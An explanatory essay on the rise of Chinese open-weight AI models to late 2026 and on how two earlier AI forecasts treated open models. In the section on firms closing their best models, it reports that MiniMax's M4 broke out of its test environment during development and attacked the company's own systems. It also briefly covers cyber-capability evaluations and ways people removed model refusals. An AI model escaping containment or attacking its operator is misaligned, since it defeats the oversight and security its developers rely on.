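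R1's MIT licence let companies sell products based on the model, and DeepSeek expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's answers. OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its output to build competing models. A start-up that wanted to use Alpaca's method commercially now had a strong reasoning model whose answers it could legally train on.

Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used the paper to reproduce the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, for about $30 of computing. Hugging Face started a project, Open R1, to rebuild the training data and training code, which DeepSeek had kept private. *AI 2027*, whose fictional Chinese company is called DeepCent, came out ten weeks after R1 and so could take it into account, but was published too early to reflect how many other Chinese companies would follow.

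### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open releases from China became much more frequent between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*. In those months Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, and the start-up Moonshot AI switched from mostly closed models to open ones. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had predicted in April 2024 that open models would fall further and further behind. In February 2025 he told investors that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek how much open release helps adoption, and Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models on 30 June.

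Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in July 2025. By 7 November, its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the top open-weight model on the Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Within a week in April 2026, three Chinese companies took the top three places among open-weight models. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives 54 points to both Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the phone maker Xiaomi, and 52 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The best closed model, GPT-5.5, scored 60.

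The lead then changed hands every few weeks. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 in June, and Moonshot followed with Kimi K3 in July. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reported that Alibaba launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised its weights for the following week. In September Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same index, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). These scores are lower than April's because Artificial Analysis changed the tests after April.

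Moonshot took the lead back on 23 October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave it 55 points and fourth place among all models, open and closed. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, noted that it had overtaken both MiMo-V2.6-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Customers could use it only through Moonshot's service until the company published the weights on 4 November.

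### The ranking in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the strongest open-weight model at the start of December, but it compared less well with closed models than it had a month earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives it 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison changed because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do poorly, including one for invented facts, and Western companies had released better models. M4, which the Shanghai company MiniMax launched on 3 December, also scores 47, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*, but MiniMax had not yet published the weights.

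Chinese models are also the best open models in other rankings, though which one comes first varies. On the Chinese test SuperCLUE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.46 in November, ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 58.95 and GLM-5.3 at 50.66, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲*. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon led with 73.62. On Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, the older Kimi K3 ranked 22nd overall in the last full week of November, Qwen3.8-Max 26th and Kimi K3.1 Pro 27th. Their scores, listed in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), are so close that the order could be due to chance.

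Hugging Face estimated in its autumn 2026 report that open models trail closed ones by two to five months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Epoch AI found an average gap of four months for early 2026. The gap depends heavily on the task. In one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, and the best closed model solved 74%. In a test of scientific work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%, and most open models less than 10%.

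Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter American chip controls and new measures by closed laboratories against distillation. Many people in the industry believe Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, though several of those laboratories deny it. The nine-month figure is an estimate of what could happen if these restrictions work, not a measurement.

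### Cyber capabilities

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in carrying out computer attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models and concludes that the two open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

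The estimate combines results from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and from simulated attacks on whole networks. On the short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The main network attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the cyber frontier. The upper figure of seven months therefore understates how far V4 Pro trails on long attacks, though AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

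AISI tested only cyber skills and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A later test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart gives some reason to doubt that they will. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

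### Downloads and derivatives by country

Chinese models also lead in downloads, though popularity is a separate question from strength, since most people who download a model want one they can run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* compared countries by downloads of popular new models on Hugging Face in 2025, and The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces its ranking. Hugging Face (2026) made a similar comparison for the year to February 2026, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* adds the American share. The third row of the table measures use instead of downloads. Its data come from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026).

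| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter, 3–9 August 2026 | 34.25 trillion | 9.17 trillion |

Hugging Face also attributes about half of all downloads on its site to models by individuals and groups with no clear home country. The shares in the second row add up to 77.5%, so they must leave out many of those models or cover a different selection. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

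*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) avoids part of this difficulty by following only about 1,500 main open models. It combines data on downloads, derivatives, use and performance, and finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. By that time Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and Chinese companies were publishing more models each month.

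In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen and 82,506 from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as Meta, which puts Meta's total at about 58,000, so Qwen had more than Google and Meta combined. It was gaining 180 to 210 a day, a rate consistent with the autumn report's figure of more than 170,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claimed over 300,000 Qwen derivatives in August. Alibaba may be counting models on other sites, and Hugging Face's figure is the safer one to use.

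The lead is even larger among new derivatives. The newsletter Technically gives Qwen's share as 70%, citing Lambert and Brand's project, and reports that Llama's share fell from about 40% in late 2023 to around 10% in March 2026. The 70% must describe the end of that period, since Qwen could not have had 70% while Llama had 40%.

Alibaba's range of model sizes explains a good part of this success. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded. It has about a hundredth of the parameters of the largest Chinese models and scores only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it is small enough to run at home. In November the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has the same score, so the Chinese lead is less secure among small models than among large ones.

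### Why publish the weights?

The firms' own statements are the most direct evidence for two motives, recruitment and adoption. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed model protects a company from its rivals only temporarily. He said that DeepSeek's real advantage was its team, and that publishing earned respect and attracted talented people. Liang had an interest in presenting the policy well, but he said this before R1 made his company famous, and DeepSeek has kept to the policy since. Li's remarks to investors show that Baidu changed course to gain users.

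Anyone can host an open model and sell access to it, which pushes the price of access down towards the cost of running the model. Alibaba can accept this because it rents out the computers that run models, so it gains more from adoption than some other firms do. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes Alibaba's open releases as an infrastructure strategy, in which Qwen became a component that other developers used repeatedly. Price competition in China also made closed models less profitable, so companies gave up less by publishing their weights. When DeepSeek offered V2 at one yuan per million input tokens in May 2024, Zhipu, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks.

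Moonshot has no large cloud business, and this shows in its licences, which have become stricter. Kimi K2's licence only required the makers of very large products to display the model's name. K3.1 Pro's licence also requires any company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

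Another proposed reason is that Chinese firms lack the chips to serve many users themselves, so they let others do it. The shortage is real. Liang said that the American ban on chip exports troubled him more than money did, and in February 2025 DeepSeek stopped taking new payments for its API because it had too few servers. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) reports that MiniMax called fast memory its biggest constraint in developing M4. None of this proves that the shortage caused the open releases, since a shortage could equally lead a company to keep its best model closed and charge more for its limited capacity.

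Distrust abroad gives Chinese firms a further reason to publish. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and Australia banned it from government devices the next week. Around the same time, Microsoft and Amazon began offering R1 from their own data centres, so customers could use it without sending anything to China. A closed R1 could hardly have reached those customers. Open weights may also bring political allies. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, a Chinese blog post translated by ChinaTalk, describes how the American government planned to restrict the use of open models after Kimi K3 came out. More than 270 companies and organisations, including Nvidia and Microsoft, signed a letter supporting open models, and K3 stayed legal. The blogger doubts that so many would have defended a closed Chinese model. These examples show benefits of open release,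 but the firms may not have planned for them.

The Chinese government supports open release, but there is less reason to think it started the practice. The five-year plan of March 2021 promised to support open-source communities. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines that encourage universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and in staff assessments. Neither document requires companies to publish their weights, and Alibaba had already been doing so for two years when the guidelines were issued. State of AI Report calls release policy a form of industrial policy, though the official document it relies on is American.

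### Are Chinese firms closing their best models?

Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 without publishing the weights. It had also kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max private in 2025, and Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max model it opened, according to the Korean developers' forum PyTorchKR, in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Withholding Qwen4-Max was therefore less of a break with earlier Qwen flagships than Stan (2026) implies in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. Alibaba still promised to open smaller Qwen4 models, and it published one with 35 billion parameters on 4 December, as Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances* notes. Meta and Google follow much the same policy.

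The decision matters because Qwen4-Max is a strong model. In late November it was ninth in Arena's ranking for building web pages, with 1,752 points. The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 17th with 1,683, a difference well outside the margin of error. The strongest Chinese model was therefore closed, at least for building web pages.

Moonshot and MiniMax still plan to publish their models but have become more careful about what they release. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. The published model solves 81% of the problems in one cybersecurity test, while a version without the restriction solved 90.5%. During development, MiniMax's M4 broke out of its closed test environment and attacked the company's own systems. MiniMax weakened the model's cyber abilities in the public version and will give a separate cyber edition only to security research institutions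 that meet its requirements. It hopes to publish M4's weights within a few weeks of the launch, after internal and outside safety reviews.

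## What did "What 2026 looks like" assume about access to models?

In August 2021 the language models anyone could download were far smaller than GPT-3, so a forecaster had little reason to expect much from open models. Kokotajlo does not mention them in any of the five chapters of *What 2026 looks like*, and nobody in the story publishes a model's weights or alters a model at home. He does write a good deal about who owns, pays for and adapts models, and some of those passages make sense only if the strongest models stay closed.

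| Chapter | Claim about access | Type | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have giant models | Stated | Happened |
| 2023 | Leading developers charge for access to their best models | Implied | Happened |
| 2024 | Companies fine-tune and distil their models | Stated | Happened |
| 2024 | They do this instead of training new or bigger ones | Stated | Did not happen |
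| 2024 | Outsiders can adapt capable models for propaganda | Implied | Happened |
| 2026 | Small firms use a large company's models instead of building their own | Stated | Happened |
| 2026 | Small firms cannot get a capable model without its owner's censorship | Implied | Did not happen |
| 2026 | A religious coalition runs its own internet services on older models | Stated | Did not happen |
| 2026 | Chinese and Russian chatbots are less advanced | Stated | Happened |
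| 2026 | Right-wing Western chatbots are less advanced | Stated | Cannot yet be judged |
| 2026 | Western firms do not build on Chinese models | Implied | Did not happen |
| All | Companies publish weights, and the public adapts them | Silence | Not scored |

### Owners and users, 2022 to 2024

In the 2022 chapter, the four companies have models about as large as GPT-3 that also handle images and video. The chapter was right about ownership, since all four companies had very large language models that year. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Meta (formerly Facebook) had OPT. But OPT handled only text, and Kokotajlo later admitted that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

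"What 2026 looks like" lists four companies with very large models but doesn't say that nobody else has one, so it leaves out open models without ruling them out. Saying so would already have been false, because a Beijing laboratory had announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, two months before the scenario came out. BLOOM, which anyone could download, was released in 2022, the year the chapter describes.

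The 2023 chapter depends on closed models. The biggest ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and bring in enough revenue to cover that cost within about a year. If the owners had published the weights, other companies could have sold access at little more than the cost of running the models, and the owners would have struggled to earn back their investment so quickly. The plot therefore works only if the leading developers keep their best models closed, or at least stop others from selling them. In her interview with Kokotajlo, Collier counts the revenue prediction as correct, noting that OpenAI's annualised revenue, which came from closed models, had passed $2 billion by the end of 2023.

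Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" predicted that in 2024 companies would stop building bigger models and spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling the ones they had. Companies did a great deal of both, and Meta used distillation to make the two smallest models in its Llama 3.2 family. But they also kept training large new models, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the prediction that they would stop building bigger ones was wrong. Kokotajlo also wrote only about companies adapting "their" models, although by 2024 thousands of people were adapting models that belonged to somebody else.

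In the same chapter, people outside the four companies use language models for propaganda. Russia uses them to produce more propaganda at lower cost, publishers fine-tune them to write headlines, and political campaigns train them to shift opinion. Kokotajlo doesn't explain how any of these people get a model, which they could build, download, or pay a company to customise. The scenario only requires that someone outside the four companies can adapt a capable model, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of open weights. OpenAI already offered customers some fine-tuning in 2021.

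Open weights turned out to be useful for propaganda, because a closed provider can cut off a propagandist. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers to write articles. Kokotajlo was right that Russian propagandists would use language models, but he did not foresee that an American company would release the weights they used.

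### Did downloadable models remove the cost barrier?

The 2026 chapter contains the story's most important claim about access. Kokotajlo wants to explain why the internet splits into a few large ideological territories instead of many small ones. Part of his explanation is the usual tendency of powerful ideologies to attract more followers. He adds a second reason, which goes as follows:

1. The large neural networks that censor and promote content are expensive to create and require expertise.
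2. Startups and small businesses therefore find it much easier to use Google's software and models than to build their own.
3. By using them, these firms also accept Google's censorship and propaganda.
4. The few organisations that can afford to build such networks end up deciding what most people see.

Step 1 was correct and still is for the strongest models. In Kokotajlo's 2025 chapter, a model that would have cost a billion dollars to train in 2020 costs ten million, because training methods and computing power have each become about ten times cheaper. Very few small businesses could spend even that much on a model.

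Step 2 compares only two choices, building a model and using Google's. A small firm in 2026 can also download one. It then pays nothing for the original training and little for fine-tuning. The main expense is running the model. A trillion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter fits on eight data-centre processors with 80 GB of memory each. At $2 an hour for each processor, a year's rent is

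8 × $2 × 24 × 365 = $140,160

This is less than a thousandth of the $200 million or more that companies in Kokotajlo's scenario spend on training. It is still too much for many small firms, but they can use a smaller model or buy access from one of the many companies that host open models. The two-year scorecard of *Situational Awareness* also notes that prices collapsed as open models came within months of the frontier.

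Step 3 fails for a firm that downloads a model, because the firm can retrain it. DeepSeek-R1 refused to discuss many subjects the Chinese government censors, or gave the official position on them. In February 2025, a month after R1's release, the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained to answer questions on these subjects. Its staff had identified about 300 censored topics and collected questions about them.

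Changing a model's general political outlook may be harder than removing its refusals. Collier observes that models from different companies, including Chinese ones, give similar answers to many controversial questions. A Chinese developer told her that the party line is a crude outer layer and that the model underneath reflects its training data. She also thinks xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had limited success in making its chatbot Grok politically different. A small firm that downloads a model may therefore escape the developer's rules but still get most of the same opinions.

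Downloadable models therefore removed the cost barrier for firms that can accept a model several months behind the best, but they did not remove every advantage Google has in the story. The most advanced propaganda in the 2026 chapter works by studying how an audience reacts and training on the results. This requires a large audience and records of what people do, which downloaded weights don't provide. Kokotajlo made a similar point to Collier, saying that Google has more of its users' data than OpenAI does, which would make it easier to measure whether a chatbot had changed somebody's mind.

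Many firms also chose to keep paying for closed models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed more than 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that open models handled only 13% of their AI work. The survey covered companies already building AI products, and Menlo gains if closed models do well, but the result supports Kokotajlo's basic point that using a large company's service is easier. However, he was wrong to write as though firms had no good alternative.

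The omission matters to the plot. If small groups in the story could download and retrain strong models, the cost of training would no longer push them into a few large territories. The territories might still form because of the pull of powerful ideologies, the other reason Kokotajlo gives, but there would probably be more of them, and even the weaker ones could use fairly recent models.

### The Christian Coalition

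Kokotajlo's example of a group that refuses Google's terms is the "Christian Coalition", a set of internet services created by Mormons, with its own email program, social network, payment processor and news aggregator. The coalition lacks money and skilled staff, so its censorship and propaganda are years behind the best, and it relies on "smaller, older models fine-tuned with less data".

No such coalition appeared, as Kokotajlo has conceded. However, the passage comes closer than any other in the story to describing the people who adapt open models. Like the coalition, they usually start with a model smaller than the best one and fine-tune it with limited data. Kokotajlo doesn't say where the coalition gets its models. It may have trained them itself, since he presents it as an attempt to build a separate set of services. The passage therefore isn't clearly a forecast of open weights.

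His estimate of the disadvantage was too pessimistic for a group willing to download a model. Gloo, an American company that makes technology for churches, had decided to build its own AI service with open models instead of paying for OpenAI's. Its chairman, the former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger, told TechCrunch in January 2025 that Gloo's engineers were already running R1, which had come out only a week earlier. Gloo's service might still be worse than a large company's in other ways, but its engineers did not have to use a model that was years old.

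Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, made the choice that Kokotajlo expected of small firms. When it added an AI search engine in August 2025, it found it easier to use Perplexity's technology than to build its own, despite its strong political identity.

### Chinese, Russian and right-wing chatbots

By 2026 in the story, each territory's chatbots have their own political and moral opinions. Kokotajlo writes that those from China, Russia and the Western right are "generally less advanced" than those from the Western left. If "less advanced" means behind the best American models, he was right about China, whose best open models still trailed by several months in early 2026. Russian developers are further behind, and some build on Chinese models. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, based its T-pro models on Qwen.

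The claim about the Western right is harder to score because Kokotajlo doesn't define which chatbots belong to it, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Musk promotes Grok as an alternative to politically correct chatbots, and Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2025. If Grok counts as right-wing, its lead is strong evidence against the prediction, at least for that year. If only chatbots from openly conservative platforms count, the prediction looks much better.

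Kokotajlo's territories also keep Chinese models in China. He expects most people to stay within one territory, and his explanation for Google's power assumes that Western startups can't build on Chinese models. If they could, Google would have far less influence over them. Many Western developers did build on Chinese models. *2025 state of ai report and predictions* (2025) quotes Nathan Benaich, who leads the State of AI Report, as saying that Qwen accounted for 40% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. The post also argues that users of open models switch quickly to better ones, so a lead like Qwen's gives its owner less power than it might seem to.

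A Chinese model can therefore be less advanced than the best American one and still be the best option for someone who needs to download and modify a model. Kokotajlo's comparison is correct, but it leaves out the reason Chinese models became so influential abroad.

### The monthly download

One line in the 2026 chapter might look like a forecast of open weights. Kokotajlo describes an AI companion that plays video games with its owner and talks intelligently about them. He writes that every month "you can download the latest version", which plays more games and is a bit smarter.

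The line is too ambiguous to count. People download new versions of ordinary games without gaining the right to alter them, and the download may be only a program that connects to a model on the company's servers. Even if the download contains the weights, the company could encrypt them. Kokotajlo never mentions players altering the model.

The model sizes in the story also make a full download unlikely. "What 2026 looks like" describes the biggest models as already having trillions of parameters in 2025, and the game-playing systems of 2026 as using even bigger models. Even one trillion parameters would be far too many for a home graphics card.

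His later comments fit a company service better. He told Collier that such companions had not caught on because processing a game's images was very expensive and OpenAI would earn little extra from a ChatGPT that could play Minecraft. Both reasons concern a company's costs and revenue, and he gave no sign that he had imagined players running the model themselves.

### Kokotajlo's revision of October 2023

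Open models would also have helped the story's treatment of censored chatbots. In the 2026 chapter, some companies try to stop their chatbots from claiming to have feelings. Users get around this by choosing their words carefully, for example by asking about "anticipation of negative reward" instead of pain, but none of them changes the model itself.

By 2023 some real users had begun retraining open models to refuse less. In May of that year the programmer Eric Hartford explained how to make an "uncensored" model. He took the examples that other developers had used to fine-tune an open model, deleted those in which the chatbot refused or moralised, and repeated the training. Without those examples to learn from, the resulting model refused far less often.

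In a comment that October, Kokotajlo wrote that he had been right to expect strong demand for uncensored chatbots but had missed an important consequence of the cost of training. The best models would be the biggest, and a handful of large technology companies would control them. Smaller models would serve dissatisfied users, but they would always be worse, so most people would use the censored ones. He therefore reversed his prediction that market pressure would produce chatbots with interesting opinions about themselves. In 2026 he wondered whether his original prediction had been right, given how Anthropic and xAI were shaping their chatbots.

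The comment describes a market with room for open models, although Kokotajlo didn't write how people would obtain the smaller models. He also assumed that models outside the large companies' control would be small. This was a fair description of most downloadable models in October 2023, but Moonshot published the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 less than two years later. After that, small size could no longer be the main reason open models trailed closed ones.

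### Did the earlier graders consider openness?

The most detailed grading, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, appeared in February 2025 and stops at the 2024 chapter. It therefore doesn't cover the passages on Google's models, the Christian Coalition or the less advanced chatbots, which are all in the 2026 chapter. The only claim about access it lists is that companies fine-tune and distill their models, and it doesn't address whether other people could do the same.

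The grader gave the predictions an average of 1.43 out of 2 for correctness. He thought Kokotajlo had done better on technical details than on society, and had slightly underestimated AI's capabilities. The three predictions that impressed him most were that revenue would cover training costs, that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

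The grading of that last prediction almost certainly involved an open model. The grader first compared the prediction with a model called "v3", presumably DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A reader pointed out that this was more than ten times too low and suggested xAI's Grok-2, at 3 × 10²⁵. The grader agreed and changed his spreadsheet. Llama 3.1, at Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵, would have been closer. Anyone could download Llama 3.1, which came from one of the largest training runs of 2024, and that is hard to reconcile with a story in which only a few companies control such models. Nobody raised this point in the discussion, which was about the amount of computing power.

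Scott Alexander was more generous. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then noted a few errors. Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports and AI's success at the board game Diplomacy to come later than they did, and had predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and was introducing it to his readers, so he had an interest in showing that its lead author had a good record.

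Kokotajlo was harder on himself when he spoke to Collier in 2026. He said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Some had appeared, but less than he had feared, and the internet had not divided into separate political systems. He had expected technology companies to keep favouring the left in their moderation and the right to build its own services in response. Instead, many companies stopped favouring the left, some moved towards Trump, and Musk bought Twitter. Kokotajlo took the fact that many left-wing users stayed on Twitter as further evidence against his prediction.

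The people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so he also thought the effect of AI propaganda could be negligible or as large as he had predicted. This uncertainty applies to the amount of propaganda and its influence, but his prediction of separate internet territories still failed, because anyone can see that they don't exist.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier mentioned open weights as a possible reason for the failure, and open weights may have played little part in it. Open-weight models make it easier for small groups to avoid a large company's censorship, but they also make propaganda cheaper to produce, as CopyCop shows. Kokotajlo's explanation, that companies and their owners changed their political behaviour, does not depend on open-weight models.

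In a comment under the story, apparently from 2023, a reader praised the predictions, asked what Kokotajlo would now change, and named the high quality of open-source models as a major recent development. Andrew Dickson's 2025 essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…* later made the omission of open-source models its main complaint, but it was aimed at newer scenarios, whose authors had already seen Llama and DeepSeek.

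## Was Situational Awareness right that open models would fall behind?

Unlike Kokotajlo in 2021, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote directly about open models, and he expected them to fall behind. His *Situational Awareness* came out on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*), when open models were doing well. Meta had published Llama 3 in April, and Aschenbrenner counted it among the frontier models. He wrote "open source", but his examples include Llama 2, so he meant open weights.

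The forecast about open models was part of a larger one about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Situational Awareness defined as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. It called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible.

### How secrecy was supposed to widen the gap

Aschenbrenner set out most of the argument in two chapters, *From GPT-4 to AGI* and *Lock Down the Labs*. It has four steps:

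1. Until about 2022 laboratories published their best methods, so open-source projects could easily compete with them.
2. The leading laboratories then stopped publishing, and by 2024 almost all important progress in algorithms took place inside them.
3. Developers were running out of internet text to train on. To get past this "data wall" they would need new methods, such as training by trial and error or on text written by other models. Whoever found these methods would keep them private.
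4. Laboratories would therefore drift apart, and the gap between closed and open models would grow a great deal "in the next couple years".

He measured the advantage in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra computing power. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computation counts as ten times more compute. He estimated that larger computers and better algorithms each multiplied effective compute by about 10^0.5, or roughly 3.2, every year. Together they give

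10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times a year

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the coming secrets would be equivalent to 10 to 100 times more compute. At tenfold growth a year, a rival with the same computers but without the secrets would be one to two years behind. Aschenbrenner did not convert his estimate into years, but the result agrees with a note to his chapter *The Project*, where he expected developers to keep releasing open models "that lag a couple years behind".

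In the same note, he also argued that training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so two or three developers would lead and a loose community of programmers could not build AGI. He still thought that older open models would be important for spreading the benefits of AI. Dickson's essay summarises Aschenbrenner's view as a prediction that open source would soon be irrelevant, which leaves out the role he saw for older models.

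Aschenbrenner also opposed publishing everything. He thought it would hand superintelligence to the Chinese government, which could build more data centres than the United States and take fewer precautions. He thought it would also spread new weapons of mass destruction to rogue states and terrorists. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter, he mentions open source only to contrast superintelligence with a harmless software package.

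### Why China would have to steal

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner wrote that China could compete by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. He did not expect hardware to hold China back for long. Chinese factories could already make chips in the same class as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total.

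Situational Awareness argued that China lacked the methods to keep up on its own. It described many Chinese models as copies of American open releases, such as Yi-34B, whose design differed from Llama 2's by a few lines of code. A newer model, Yi-Large, had reached GPT-4's class more than a year after GPT-4 came out. The paper expected that if American laboratories stopped publishing, Chinese developers would lose their source of ideas and get stuck at the data wall. It therefore considered theft the most likely way for China to keep up, and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months.

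This conclusion also requires that rivals be unable to work out the methods themselves. Aschenbrenner argued for this less carefully than for the value of the secrets, and some of his own remarks count against it. He believed someone could explain the recipe for a breakthrough in a one-hour call, and he observed that in deep learning "some version of the obvious and simple thing just works" in the end. He also guessed publicly that a small amount of trial-and-error training might teach models to correct their mistakes and reason for longer. A method that short and simple is hard to protect from spies, but also easy for others to discover.

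Aschenbrenner's historical example of secrecy was the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite secret. German physicists then measured graphite wrongly, had no published figure to check against, and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thought had doomed their project. But AI companies sell access to their models, so competitors can see which approaches work. OpenAI hid how it trained o1, but anyone who used o1 could tell that long reasoning improved the answers. In the quotation that opens *Parting Thoughts*, the physicist James Chadwick recalls realising in 1941 that "sooner or later these ideas could not be peculiar to us", which fits this case better than the graphite story does.

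### The verdicts

| Claim | Type | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American laboratories keep new algorithms private | Stated | From 2024 | Happened |
| Rivals cannot work out the new methods themselves | Implied | To mid-2026 | Did not happen |
| The gap between closed and open models widens dramatically | Stated | To mid-2026 | Did not happen |
| Key breakthroughs leak to the Chinese government | Stated | To mid-2026 | Cannot yet be judged |
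| Open models lag by about two years | Stated | As AGI approaches | Cannot yet be judged |
| Two or three developers lead | Stated | As AGI approaches | Cannot yet be judged |
| Open models spread the benefits of AI | Stated | As AGI approaches | Happened |

### Did the laboratories stop publishing?

In its 2015 founding announcement, quoted in Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish. Its 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and described the training data. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI had become secretive more than a year before Aschenbrenner wrote, so this part of his argument was as much description as forecast.

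Situational Awareness was right that the secrecy would last and spread. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish, and was delaying strategic papers on generative AI by six months. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose, fell from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The index is weaker evidence, because its compilers revised the questions and added companies in 2025.

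Meta was the main exception. It described the training of Llama 3.1 in great detail in July 2024, but has kept its strongest model closed since April 2026. American laboratories still publish a lot of safety research. That doesn't contradict Aschenbrenner, who was writing about methods that make models more capable.

### Did rivals get the methods anyway?

DeepSeek released R1 and its trial-and-error training method seven and a half months after Situational Awareness was published. This kind of training was one of the secrets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect, and OpenAI's lead in it had lasted only four months. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI research executive, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI had little to gain from admitting this, so it is good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to steal those ideas.

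Part of the method was public before the essay. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced the technique of comparing each answer's reward with its group's average.

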